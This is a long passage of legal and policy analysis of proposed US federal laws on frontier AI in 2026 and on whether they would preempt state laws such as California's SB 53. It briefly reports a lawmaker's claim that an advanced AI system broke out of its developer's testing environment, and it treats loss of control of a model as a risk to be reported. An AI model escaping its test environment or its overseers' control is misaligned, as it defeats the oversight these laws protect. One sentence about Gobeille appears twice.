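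The sunset is meant to force Congress to return to the subject, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. When a similar sunset approached for credit reporting, Congress made the ceiling permanent. This time the federal duties would expire too, so supporters of regulation would also need Congress to act. The draft doesn't specify what happens to existing state laws after the sunset. California could probably enforce SB 53 again, since preemption does not repeal a state statute. Developers might argue that the legislature would have to pass the law again because the act had forbidden it to "continue in effect".

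### What "specifically regulating" might mean

Some commentators read section 121 as covering only the three frontier laws and future laws like them. Trahan's office reads it more broadly. The office says the act would "federalize" the three laws and preempt, at least in part, two more California laws. One requires developers to disclose their training data, and the other requires watermarks on AI-generated images, audio and video. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* points out that the bill itself does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

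Bullock expects courts to go further and look at what a state law does. He thinks a law would probably be preempted if it mainly serves to regulate development, or if companies can realistically comply only by changing how they develop models, even if the legislature described it as a rule on deployment. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so there is no direct precedent. He reads it as narrower than "relating to", which would reach any law with a connection to AI development, but broader than CAN-SPAM's "expressly regulates", which he thinks depends only on what a law names on its face.

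His main authority is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). After a 2008 undercover video showed workers at a California slaughterhouse abusing cows too sick to stand, California barred slaughterhouses from butchering animals that could not walk and from selling their meat. Federal rules let inspectors pass some pigs in that condition, and federal law bars states from adding requirements on a slaughterhouse's operations. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument by the California law's defenders that at least the sales ban regulated commerce rather than operations. Justice Kagan wrote that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses", and that otherwise a state could impose any rule on them "just by framing it as a ban on the sale of meat".

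The Court used similar reasoning in *Engine Manufacturers* to hold that a rule on buying vehicles can count as an emission standard, so Bullock's prediction has good support. But section 121 expressly protects laws on offering AI products and includes the word "specifically", while the meat statute lacks that word and has no exception for laws on selling meat. Striking down every law that affects training would give the exception and the word "specifically" little effect. Bullock accepts that they would probably save some laws that affect development without targeting it.

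Kagan also distinguished state bans on slaughtering horses for human consumption, which keep horses out of the slaughterhouse altogether and don't dictate how workers handle them there. By analogy, a state might have a better chance of defending a ban on companion chatbots for children than a rule about how developers must train them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) makes a similar point about employment in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), saying that states could forbid employers to use AI at all but calling that a blunt and unlikely measure.

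### Two examples

California's AB 2013, which xAI is challenging in court, requires developers to post a summary of the data they used to train a generative AI system. Trahan's office and Bullock conclude that section 121 would preempt it. Training is part of development, and AB 2013 applies specifically to AI developers, so the exception for general laws does not apply.

California could still argue that the law regulates what a company discloses at deployment, not how it trains, but this would probably not be enough. In the state's favor, the duty arises when a developer makes a system available to the public, and the developer may train on whatever it likes as long as it publishes the summary. Bullock's functional test also helps the state, because a company with good records could comply without changing its training. But courts often treat a duty to disclose as regulating the activity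 disclosed, as the Supreme Court did with health plans in *Gobeille*, and these summaries are entirely about training.

Courts often treat a duty to disclose an activity as regulation of that activity, as the Supreme Court did with health plans in *Gobeille*, and these summaries are entirely about training.

If AB 2013 were preempted, nothing would replace it, since the federal transparency report would not have to describe training data. Trahan's office presents this as a benefit because the California law has no size threshold and so burdens startups and open-source developers as well as the largest companies.

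For the second example, suppose a state forbids companies from offering minors a chatbot that encourages self-harm. Most operators could try to comply by checking ages, filtering conversations or changing the chatbot's instructions. None of that is development, so the law would very likely survive. The law firm DLA Piper expects laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots to remain unaffected (*Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

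Now suppose the state sets the standard so high that companies can meet it only by retraining the model, not by adding filters. The law's text still concerns offering a product, which section 121 protects. But under Bullock's test the law would probably fall, because companies could comply only by changing development. He puts Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act and similar child-safety laws in this uncertain group. The result would depend on expert evidence about what filters can do, and could change as filters improve. It could also differ between companies, since a business that licenses a model usually can't retrain it and would have to switch suppliers or leave the market.

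The draft is probably best read as allowing a state law on AI products that makes a developer change its model, unless the law prescribes how to train the model, because the exception for offering AI products doesn't depend on how companies comply. The risk of preemption is still large enough to deter a legislature from passing such a law. Congress could remove that risk by adding one sentence providing that a law on AI products stands even if a developer has to change its model to comply.

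### The case for a national ceiling

In their op-ed *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), the draft's sponsors, Obernolte and Trahan, argue that the risks of AI cross state lines because companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all 50. They say that protections should not depend on where a person lives, and that a single standard would extend them to everyone while giving developers the clarity to invest. State attorneys general could enforce that standard, so it would not depend on federal officials alone.

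The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the recommendation that followed Trump's executive order, would bar states from regulating AI development because such development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. It calls for one light national standard, "not fifty discordant ones". The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* agrees, describing state AI laws as confusing, contradictory and costly. But the White House also opposes any new federal rulemaking body for AI, which fits poorly with the draft act's plan to let CAISI license auditors and write binding rules.

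OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), two days before the draft appeared. It sets out the "reverse federalism" that Lehane later defended, in which Congress adopts what the states have already worked out. OpenAI wants federal law to build on the three state laws, with yearly audits and mandatory CAISI evaluations of the most capable models before release, although CAISI could not block a release. Once that system is in place, Congress would preempt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks", but states could still legislate on subjects such as youth protection and electricity.

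In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology that shares the blueprint's title, Khan (2026) warns that if Congress preempted first, state law would be gone before the federal system worked. Preemption can take effect at once, but the evaluation methods and qualified auditors that system needs do not exist yet. OpenAI's text puts the framework first, whereas the Obernolte-Trahan draft would create the gap Khan describes.

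Bullock, who opposes the draft as written, gives the most developed version of the argument from federal capacity. He thinks AI may require serious regulation within ten years, and possibly within two, and that only the federal government has the expertise and resources to do it. Since an agency takes years to build, he argues, Congress should start now. The draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI, up from its current $15 million.

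Audits are one example of the difference. Illinois lets the developer choose and pay its auditor, and its act gives no agency explicit power to write detailed audit rules. Bullock expects auditors to compete for business by being undemanding. CAISI could set conflict-of-interest rules and revoke the licenses of bad auditors. Commerce could also require more than the bare framework that xAI publishes in California. The department would have to be willing to use these powers, however, and Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns.

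Federal capacity is a good reason for Congress to pass a law, but it does not by itself justify barring state laws. CAISI could license auditors while SB 53 remained in force. The case for a ceiling depends on the cost of complying with different state laws, which depends on how much those laws differ.

### How far state laws diverge

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine sets of rules for frontier AI. Six were state bills, including the three enacted laws and California's vetoed SB 1047. The others were the European Union's code of practice, a set of international commitments made in Seoul, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call for a published safety framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation. They differ on which companies and risks to cover, how quickly to report incidents, and whether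 to require outside audits. CSIS also found that the more demanding state proposals had failed while the moderate ones became law.

The three enacted laws differ even less from one another. A developer can handle most of the differences by reporting within 72 hours, hiring an auditor and filing its registrations, and it can publish much the same framework under all three. This means some extra work for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but they are far from facing fifty conflicting standards.

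State AI law as a whole is much more varied. Legislators have introduced hundreds of bills on subjects from hiring to deepfakes, but most concern how people use AI, which section 121 leaves to the states. The draft would therefore displace state law where it is most uniform and leave much of the variation in place.

Supporters of a ceiling can reply that state rules may not stay uniform. CSIS observed that newer state bills had dropped the power to shut down a model, one of the most disputed parts of SB 1047. But in November 2026 California officials recommended a shutdown power, standards and testing. If California adopts these and other states choose different requirements, a developer could not satisfy them all with one document.

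### The objections

Bullock considers the loss of those future laws the biggest problem with the draft. State legislators meant the current laws as a first step, and he expects them to pass stronger ones between 2027 and 2029 as the risks become harder to deny. Section 121 would block any that regulate model development. Since Congress passes AI laws far less readily than states do, the 2026 rules could stay in place long after they become inadequate. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported similar fears among state lawmakers, and the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release.

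Child-safety groups object to the chatbot problem, and they would get little in return because the draft has no child-safety rules for AI products. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly preempt part of a Texas law that forbids developing AI with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material. Trahan's office replies that general laws against such material would survive. That is true, but those laws punish people who make or share the images, while the Texas law also applies to the developer of the tool.

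ARI extends the objection to civil rights and employment, arguing that evidence of a discriminatory algorithm is often in training records that only the developer holds. The argument overstates the draft's effect, since a plaintiff suing under a general civil rights law could still demand those records in court. But a state could no longer require AI developers in particular to create or keep them.

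The whistleblower section protects current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law on AI, and it provides double back pay. Bullock objects that it doesn't protect people who report a serious danger that breaks no law, whereas SB 53 protects some safety staff who do. The text is less clear than he suggests, because it also protects disclosures "under paragraphs (8) and (9)" of the statute for federal civil servants, and paragraph (8) includes substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. A court would have to decide whether that reference protects employees of private companies. Bullock reports that Trahan's office was open to fixing the section.

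The narrow federal whistleblower protection would do less harm if state protections stayed in force. They might, because under the reasoning in *English*, a ban on retaliation regulates employment rather than model development. But Trahan's office lists whistleblower rules among the standards that the act would federalize.

Some in the technology industry had the opposite complaint. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a trade group that broadly supported the effort, told Roll Call that the "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules could expose trade secrets.

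### One-to-one preemption

Bullock proposes a middle option between the draft and no preemption, in which federal law would displace state laws only where it replaces them. State laws on frontier transparency, incident reports and catastrophic-risk audits would give way to federal rules on the same subjects, while AB 2013, the Texas law and the chatbot laws would stay. He calls this "a very reasonable compromise" and predicts that most of the AI safety community, and groups such as child-safety advocates, would then support the bill or stop opposing it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI similarly told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

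To carry this out, Congress would have to limit section 121 to frontier developers, delay it until the matching federal duties were working, and decide what counts as a match. If a match means the same duty, a federal audit rule would displace Illinois's audit, but California could still order a dangerous model shut down because Congress has no rule on shutdowns. If it means the same risk, as in OpenAI's blueprint, the federal audit rule would block the shutdown order too. Khan expects years of litigation over OpenAI's phrase unless Congress defines it precisely. The July 2026 FRONTIER Act defines its ceiling by duties: transparency, audits and incident reports.

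## The FRONTIER Act of July 2026: a ceiling on transparency, audits and incident reports

On July 23, 2026, seven weeks after releasing their draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act. The bill is shorter than the draft and would bar state rules on three subjects instead of on model development as a whole. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats signed on. One of them, Erin Houchin of Indiana, said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The House sent the bill, H.R. 9925, to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action.

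### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into three tiers. Each tier owes everything the tier below it owes, plus more:

- A frontier developer, defined by the same computing threshold as in the three states, must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. It must also report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred.
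- A large frontier developer also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. It must publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does, register with the department, and normally report every three months on catastrophic risks from internal use.
- A very large frontier developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also retain a licensed independent verification organization, which reports at least every six months on whether the developer's framework and practices are good enough.

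Daniel Parshall, who runs the Canary Institute for AI Policy, estimates that the top tier contains about five companies (Parshall, 2026, *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*). A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, license the verifiers and receive the reports. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

The sponsors took several of these duties from the states. The 72-hour deadline and the registration system resemble those in New York and Illinois, and the annual compliance audit follows Illinois closely. The bill's incident reporting rules are stricter than those of any of the three states, because developers would have to report stolen model weights or loss of control of a model even if nobody was hurt. Parshall reads "loss of control" as covering any model that escapes its test environment, but he wants Congress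 to define the term.

The bill's size tests leave a gap because a company must meet both the revenue test and the spending test, as notes Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill. A research company that sells nothing could therefore spend well over $10 billion and stay out of the top tier. The states' size tests use only revenue. A frontier developer with $600 million in annual revenue and $900 million in AI spending over three years would have to publish a framework under all three state laws but not under the federal one, and the bill's ceiling could still stop the states from requiring it.

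The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them, so any change could only widen this gap. Raising the spending threshold would release more companies from federal framework and audit duties without giving the states back any power to impose their own.

### The three barred subjects

Section 9 of the bill begins by defining a "Covered Subject Area" in three parts.

The transparency part covers what a developer discloses, to a state or to anyone else, about how it manages and tests for catastrophic risk and about model capabilities relevant to that risk. This includes disclosures under state requirements for frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. It does not include the summaries required by California's training-data law, because they are unrelated to catastrophic risk. That law would probably survive the July text, although the June draft would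 probably have preempted it.

It is harder to tell whether the Act preempts state bans on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that it does, because a rule against false disclosures is an obligation with respect to disclosure. The federal replacement is narrower, forbidding only knowing falsehoods in transparency reports. If the state bans were preempted, anyone challenging a lie in a developer's safety framework would have to rely on general fraud and consumer law.

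The audit part covers any outside assessment of a developer's work on catastrophic risk. It includes any requirement to obtain a certification or registration, or to give someone access to a model, when the requirement relates to reducing catastrophic risk. It clearly covers Illinois's audit and the independent testing that California officials recommended in November. New York and Illinois could argue that it doesn't cover their registration forms, because a list of a company's addresses and owners doesn't reduce any risk.

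The incident-reporting part is the broadest. Its heading refers to "Frontier AI", but its text covers reports to government of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". The bill takes its definition of AI from a 2020 statute, and that definition covers almost any system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. The incident-reporting clause also does not mention catastrophic risk, which appears in every clause of the other two parts.

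Suppose a state required the makers of diagnostic software to report errors that injured patients. Read literally, the bill would bar that requirement, even though the software falls far below 10^26 operations and its maker would owe no federal report under the bill. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* warns of this kind of spillover into laws protecting patients and consumers, although it doesn't identify the responsible clause.

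A state could ask a judge to read the clause more narrowly. The heading points to frontier models, and the listed examples, such as stolen weights and loss of control, are mostly frontier concerns. A second clause covers "other events" that bear on catastrophic harm, and the word "other" suggests that the incidents in the first clause do too. These arguments are reasonable, but courts don't normally let a heading override the text beneath it. Adding the word "frontier" before "AI model" would remove the ambiguity.

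### What "new" might mean

Under the bill, no state or local government may "adopt or enforce" a law or other requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers with respect to a covered subject. The bill doesn't define "new", and whether SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 survive depends largely on what that word means.

In everyday English, a new obligation is one that did not exist before. On that reading, the three laws would stay in force, but states could not add to them. King likewise writes that the bill would take precedence over "new state laws". States could also point to the drafting history. The June draft would have barred state laws from continuing in effect, while the July bill omits that language and adds the word "new".

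This reading is hard to apply because the bill sets no cutoff date. The Clean Air Act has one for California's exception, and SB 53 has one for the local rules it displaces. If Congress acts in 2027, a court would have to decide whether Illinois's audit duty, which was enacted in 2026 but starts in 2028, is new. New York's power to add reporting requirements by regulation raises the same problem. This reading would also leave developers with three state regimes and a federal one, although Obernolte's office describes the aim as a "uniform national standard".

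"New" could instead mean beyond what federal law requires. The clause would then work much like the standard ban on state requirements "in addition to or different from" federal ones. States could keep duties that match the federal duties, as in *Medtronic*, and attach their own penalties. This reading also gives "substantive" a purpose, because a second penalty for breaking the same rule adds a remedy but arguably no substantive obligation. One argument against it is that the sponsors could have used the standard phrase to get this result but chose different wording.

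"New" could also describe any duty a state imposes on a developer. All state duties on the three subjects would then be preempted, including exact copies of federal ones. But under this reading, the ban would mean the same thing without the word "new". Another clause in section 9 refers to "substantive obligations" on developers without "new", and courts usually presume that such a difference is deliberate.

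The sponsors evidently meant to displace the existing laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the clause as "aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and gives the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples. That description is hard to reconcile with the reading that "new" protects laws already in force. It fits better with a ban on additional requirements, because each of the three laws has some.

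A court would give the summary little weight. Judges who consult legislative history tend to trust committee reports most, because they come from a body that studied the bill. This summary is a handout from one sponsor's office about the text as introduced. Some justices would not look at it, and in *Franklin* the Supreme Court looked first to the plain wording of a preemption clause. A judge who found "new" ambiguous could still consult the summary, but it repeats the word without explaining it. The same paragraph would carry more weight if a committee adopted it in its report.

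The Act is probably best read as barring only state rules that exceed federal law, since that reading gives each word effect and still produces mostly uniform rules. It is only slightly stronger than the alternatives, so a developer in California could reasonably prepare for any of the three outcomes. Litigation over the word "new" could last longer than the transition to the federal system. Congress could avoid it by deleting the word or by naming the laws it wants to displace or keep.

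### The four kinds of state law that section 9 protects

Section 9's exceptions let states enforce "generally applicable" laws that do not target AI developers. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, found very little agreement among experts on what that phrase means in AI proposals. The words about targeting help because they keep statutes written for AI companies out of the exception and ordinary fraud, contract and injury law within it. California's November suit against OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law would have a good chance of continuing. A claim under that law would be weaker if the only unlawful act it alleged was a violation of SB 53.

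States may also regulate how businesses and individuals use or deploy AI, as long as they put no substantive obligations on developers "with respect to model development, training, evaluation, or release". This condition only limits an exception to the ban, though a developer might cite it as proof that states may not regulate development at all. A state law needs the exception only if the ban covers it, and the ban covers disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting. A state rule on how to train a model falls into none of these categories, so it doesn't need the exception.

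The other two exceptions are simpler. One protects laws on harm to minors from AI, including rules on self-harm content, age checks and parental controls. This exception answers the child-safety groups' main objection to the June draft. The other protects rules on state governments' own purchases and use of AI, so California could refuse to buy from a developer that publishes no safety framework. The Ninth Circuit similarly let local governments in California choose cleaner vehicles for their own fleets.

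All four exceptions limit only section 9, so implied preemption remains possible, as in *Geier*. The most likely dispute is over shutdown orders. The express ban does not cover a state's power to suspend a dangerous model, and the bill makes the Commerce Secretary's emergency procedure exclusive only among federal officials. A developer could still argue that a state order obstructs that procedure, under which companies get notice and a hearing and each order expires unless the Secretary renews it.

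### Whistleblowers

Section 9 does not mention retaliation against employees. State bans on retaliation should survive the express clause, because it covers disclosures "by a developer" and a whistleblower acts on their own. *English* would also help California and Illinois against an implied preemption claim. If the duties in SB 53 and SB 315 were preempted, the two states' bans would still protect employees who report a serious danger, but not those who report a violation of those duties.

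The anonymous internal channels that California and Illinois require are less likely to survive preemption. The developer must give monthly updates to the employee who made a report, and its lawyers could argue that each update is a disclosure to an "other person" about catastrophic risk. That reading is strained, but the text does not rule it out.

The federal bill has no protection for whistleblowers. The June draft had a section on them, but the sponsors left it out of the bill. ARI objects that employees would have no way to report violations of the act. An employee could use the bill's confidential channel for reporting safety incidents, which is open to the public, but Parshall points out that nothing in the bill would stop the company from firing that employee. He suggests restoring the June language as a tenth section.

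### From enactment to the first federal audit

The bill has no general effective date, so by default it would take effect the day the president signed it. The ban on state rules would begin that day, but most of the federal duties would begin later. ARI's president, Brad Carson, says that the private market for overseeing developers "will take years to set up" while preemption "would be effective immediately".

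The table shows the worst case for the states, in which "new" covers every state duty.

| Time | Federal duties | State duties |
|---|---|---|
| Enactment | Transparency reports with new models; 24-hour reports to law enforcement where lives are at risk | Frameworks, incident reports, internal-use summaries, transparency reports and audits all stop |
| Within 180 days | Commerce opens the channels for incident and internal-use reports and issues rules on frameworks and verifiers | None |
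| One year | Large developers publish frameworks, register and hire compliance auditors | None |
| One year after Commerce licenses a verifier with capacity | Very large developers retain a verifier | No state equivalent existed |

Carson is right about frameworks. California could stop enforcing them up to a year before federal law required them. Developers would probably leave their frameworks online, but during that gap no law aimed at frontier developers would make them keep the promises they had published.

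The gap in incident reporting could last about six months. The bill requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours through a channel that Commerce has 180 days to open, and they have nowhere to send reports until it does. During that period, a developer would not have to report another Hugging Face break-in to any government within 72 hours unless another law required it. If Commerce missed its deadline, the gap would last longer, and the bill provides no fallback.

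Carson directs this charge at audits, where it is weaker. Even if Commerce issued its rules on day 180 and licensed a suitable verifier the same day, developers would still have a year to hire one, and the first assessment could arrive about two years after enactment. But no state requires that kind of assessment, so no state duty would lapse in the meantime. The federal counterpart to Illinois's audit is the annual compliance audit, which doesn't need a licensed verifier. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, developers would have to hire compliance auditors by March 2028, two months after Illinois's requirement was due to begin.

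There might be no gap. If "new" exempts existing laws, they would stay in force throughout. If it bars only requirements that exceed federal law, whether there is a gap depends on whether a federal duty counts before it takes effect. A developer could argue that a state framework requirement exceeds federal law until a federal one takes effect, which would suspend SB 53 for a year and then revive it.

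The bill also doesn't address pending cases. Its ban on enforcement could stop California from seeking penalties for violations of SB 53 that predate the act, such as those the Midas Project alleges against OpenAI. California would have a good counterargument, because courts are reluctant to apply a statute to past conduct without a clear instruction.

A simple amendment keeping state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready would close most of the gap. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which otherwise praised the bill, wants this, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. Congress could borrow the approach of the three states' own laws, whose duties give way only to qualifying federal rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*.

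The June draft's ceiling would have lapsed if Congress did nothing, but the bill has no sunset, so lifting its ceiling would take a new statute. The history of credit reporting suggests that states may not have lost much through this change.

Permanence also makes a successful lawsuit against the federal duties more dangerous. Parshall warns that if a court struck down the transparency sections, for instance as compelled speech, the ban on state rules could remain in force without them. An ordinary severability clause would make that more likely, because it preserves the rest of the statute. Congress would instead need a clause that ends the ban on any subject where a court strikes down the matching federal duty. Without one, states could argue that the ban should fall too, citing *Murphy*, in which the Supreme Court refused to keep the rest of the gambling statute after striking down its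 central provision.

### State attorneys general as enforcers of federal law

State attorneys general would lose much of their power to enforce their own states' frontier laws but could enforce the federal one. Any of them could opt in to receive incident reports, summaries of internal-use risks, audit reports and verifiers' assessments. Those who opted in could also sue developers for penalties and court orders. This would apply to all 50 states, so Ohio, for example, could sue a frontier developer without passing its own AI law.

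The federal bill's penalties are heavier than California's. Both allow up to $1 million per violation, but the federal bill counts each day as a separate violation, so a developer that published its framework 30 days late could owe up to $30 million. The bill would also penalize small frontier developers, which the main clauses of the three state laws do not.

The federal government would keep control of the cases. A state would have to notify the US attorney general, who could intervene, before suing, or at the time of filing if earlier notice wasn't feasible. Once the federal government sued a developer over a violation, no state could start its own case over the same violation, and any state case already under way would pause. The state case would resume only if a court dismissed the federal one without a binding decision on the merits. A federal administration friendly to a developer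 could therefore file first and settle cheaply.

Opting in also depends on the Commerce Department. States may opt in "pursuant to" the Under Secretary's regulations, but the bill makes those regulations optional (the Under Secretary "may" write them) and sets no deadline. If the Under Secretary issued none, a state could argue that the statute itself gives it the right to opt in, but it might have to win that argument before it could sue anyone. Congress could remove the problem by changing "may" to "shall".

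These powers wouldn't let a state decide what developers must do. California's attorney general could sue over a missing framework, but Commerce would set the framework's minimum contents. The Office of Emergency Services, which now receives California's incident reports, would have no right to the federal ones.

### Supporters and critics

The narrower ceiling won over several opponents of the June draft, which more than 200 state legislators from 42 states had protested in a letter. King recounts that Bullock had called that draft "net-negative as written". Bullock described the July bill as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he still saw flaws. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, also went from opposition to support once the sponsors limited preemption to the catastrophic risks that the federal system addresses, according to the Office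 of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*.

King supports the ceiling because he thinks national rules are best where state laws would duplicate reporting work or contradict one another. In his view, the bill covers those subjects and largely leaves the use of AI to the states. He is right about duplication, since a developer would otherwise send similar incident reports to several governments. Contradictions are harder to find in the three existing laws, because a developer can comply with all of them at once.

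ARI acknowledges that the sponsors resolved some of its earlier concerns, and its remaining objections go beyond preemption. It objects to letting developers judge whether a risky model's benefits justify releasing it. For the largest companies, a licensed verifier would review that judgment and recommend corrections. But the bill expressly requires the developer only to describe its response, and leaves Commerce to decide by regulation when correction is mandatory. A state that found this too weak could not add a stricter outside review, because third-party assessment is one of the three barred subjects.

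The technology industry was more reserved. TechNet, a network of technology executives, welcomed the bill as part of a continuing conversation but did not endorse it. Bullock praised the bill but expected passing it to be "a pretty heavy lift".

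## The proposals of autumn 2026: a Senate override and two federal floors

In September 2026, while the FRONTIER Act was pending in two House committees, Reuters reported that three senators were drafting a tougher federal law that would also override state AI laws. By the end of November, Trahan and a second group of House members had instead proposed federal minimums that states could exceed.

### The Senate negotiators' draft

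The three senators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the Reuters report, which relied on two Senate aides, a lobbyist involved in the talks and another person familiar with them. The draft would apply to the most capable models, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with such models.

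Developers would owe a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds, but under a duty of care the government could argue that a lenient threshold, such as xAI's for dishonesty, was itself careless. The strength of that argument would depend on the final wording, because a developer could more easily show that it had the goal of preventing a catastrophe than that it took every reasonable step to prevent one.

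The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. The July FRONTIER Act is more detailed. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model's development and internal use as well as its deployment, but only after finding that a catastrophic risk was present or impending. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. A company that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million a day.

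Stan says the main fight in the Senate talks is over who runs the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

The override of state law is the least certain part of the draft. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and "override" could mean anything from a bar on state laws in the July bill's three subjects to something like the 2025 moratorium, which Cruz had helped negotiate. Cruz wrote on X that he was working with Klobuchar and Thune on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. The state laws also cover cyberattacks and models that escape control. If the senators limited the federal duty to biological and nuclear threats but overrode state law on frontier safety in general, developers would lose their state duties on the other risks without any federal duties to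 replace them.

A federal duty of care would also raise the question whether people injured by a model could still sue for negligence under state law. A ban on state "requirements" would normally cover such suits. Plaintiffs could answer, citing *Medtronic*, that negligence law merely repeats the federal duty. That argument is strongest while the federal duty is general. Once a federal office had tested and cleared a model, the developer could argue, as Monsanto did about its approved label, that a jury may not demand more than the government did. Klobuchar's condition would strengthen the federal law but could also cause that law to displace more state law.

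Cruz canceled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. In September he said the committee might hold one after all. It is unclear whether the talks have since produced a bill. Any bill the senators introduced would lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passed it first.

### The two House proposals

Both House proposals appeared on November 19, the day after California officials recommended that the state set its own safety standards and gain a shutdown power. Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised to release the full text later, according to the news release carried by Targeted News Service. The July bill barred "new" state obligations, but the revision would keep state standards stronger than the federal ones and displace weaker ones.

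That change would remove most of the dispute over the word "new", because a state law's survival would depend on its strength rather than its date. It also partly addresses ARI's July objection to preempting state safeguards. It is not clear whether Obernolte, her partner on the July bill, accepts the change.

The second proposal is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, from Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah. Its sponsors first released an outline, described in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Frontier developers would have to adopt safety frameworks, report incidents, disclose more about their models and have an outside party check their work. The government could impose civil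 penalties and use "targeted emergency authority" to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger.

Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" that would let states adopt stronger protections. Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. The sponsors published a discussion draft of the full text on December 2, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The draft is not yet a bill before Congress.

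Trahan's revision expressly displaces weaker state standards, while Jacobs promised room for stronger ones and did not mention weaker ones. The difference mostly affects paperwork. If federal law requires a report within 72 hours and a state requires the same report within 15 days, a developer can meet both deadlines by filing within 72 hours, but it still has to file twice. Displacing the state duty removes the second filing, and the public loses little as long as the state office that handles incidents can get the federal report. The July bill did not guarantee that access.

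### The case for a floor

Advocates of a floor argue that states can respond to a new danger sooner than Congress can. The record so far supports them, since three states enacted frontier AI laws between September 2025 and July 2026 while Congress enacted none. CSIS describes the states as "laboratories of democracy" that have tried several approaches Congress could learn from. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the June draft as a serious attempt but said "the states should continue to lead on AI protections", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

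They also worry that federal officials may not enforce a federal law. Under a floor, a state could enforce its own stronger requirements even if federal officials did nothing. California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that a state can be willing to sue one of its largest companies, although that case rests on a general business law and is only weeks old. Giving state attorneys general an independent right to enforce federal law would address much of this concern without a floor, but it would not help if Commerce set the federal requirements too low.

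The third argument is about risks that legislators can't yet describe. Jacobs wants a law that adapts as the technology changes. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the Washington Examiner that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and trades away future protections as well as existing ones. Discussing the same draft with Roll Call, Brad Carson of ARI called preemption a "generational mistake."

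In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warned that passing it could forestall stronger regulation just as the risks were growing. A weak federal law does less damage if it is a floor, because states can add stricter requirements. It can still do some damage, because legislators who believe Congress has dealt with a subject may move on to other issues.

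The third argument seems the strongest. Congress could speed up federal action by giving an agency broad powers, and it could improve enforcement by letting states sue. But no drafter can set the right duties for models that don't exist yet. The incident definitions in the state laws did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which happened within a year of SB 53's signing.

### Whether the strictest state would govern everyone

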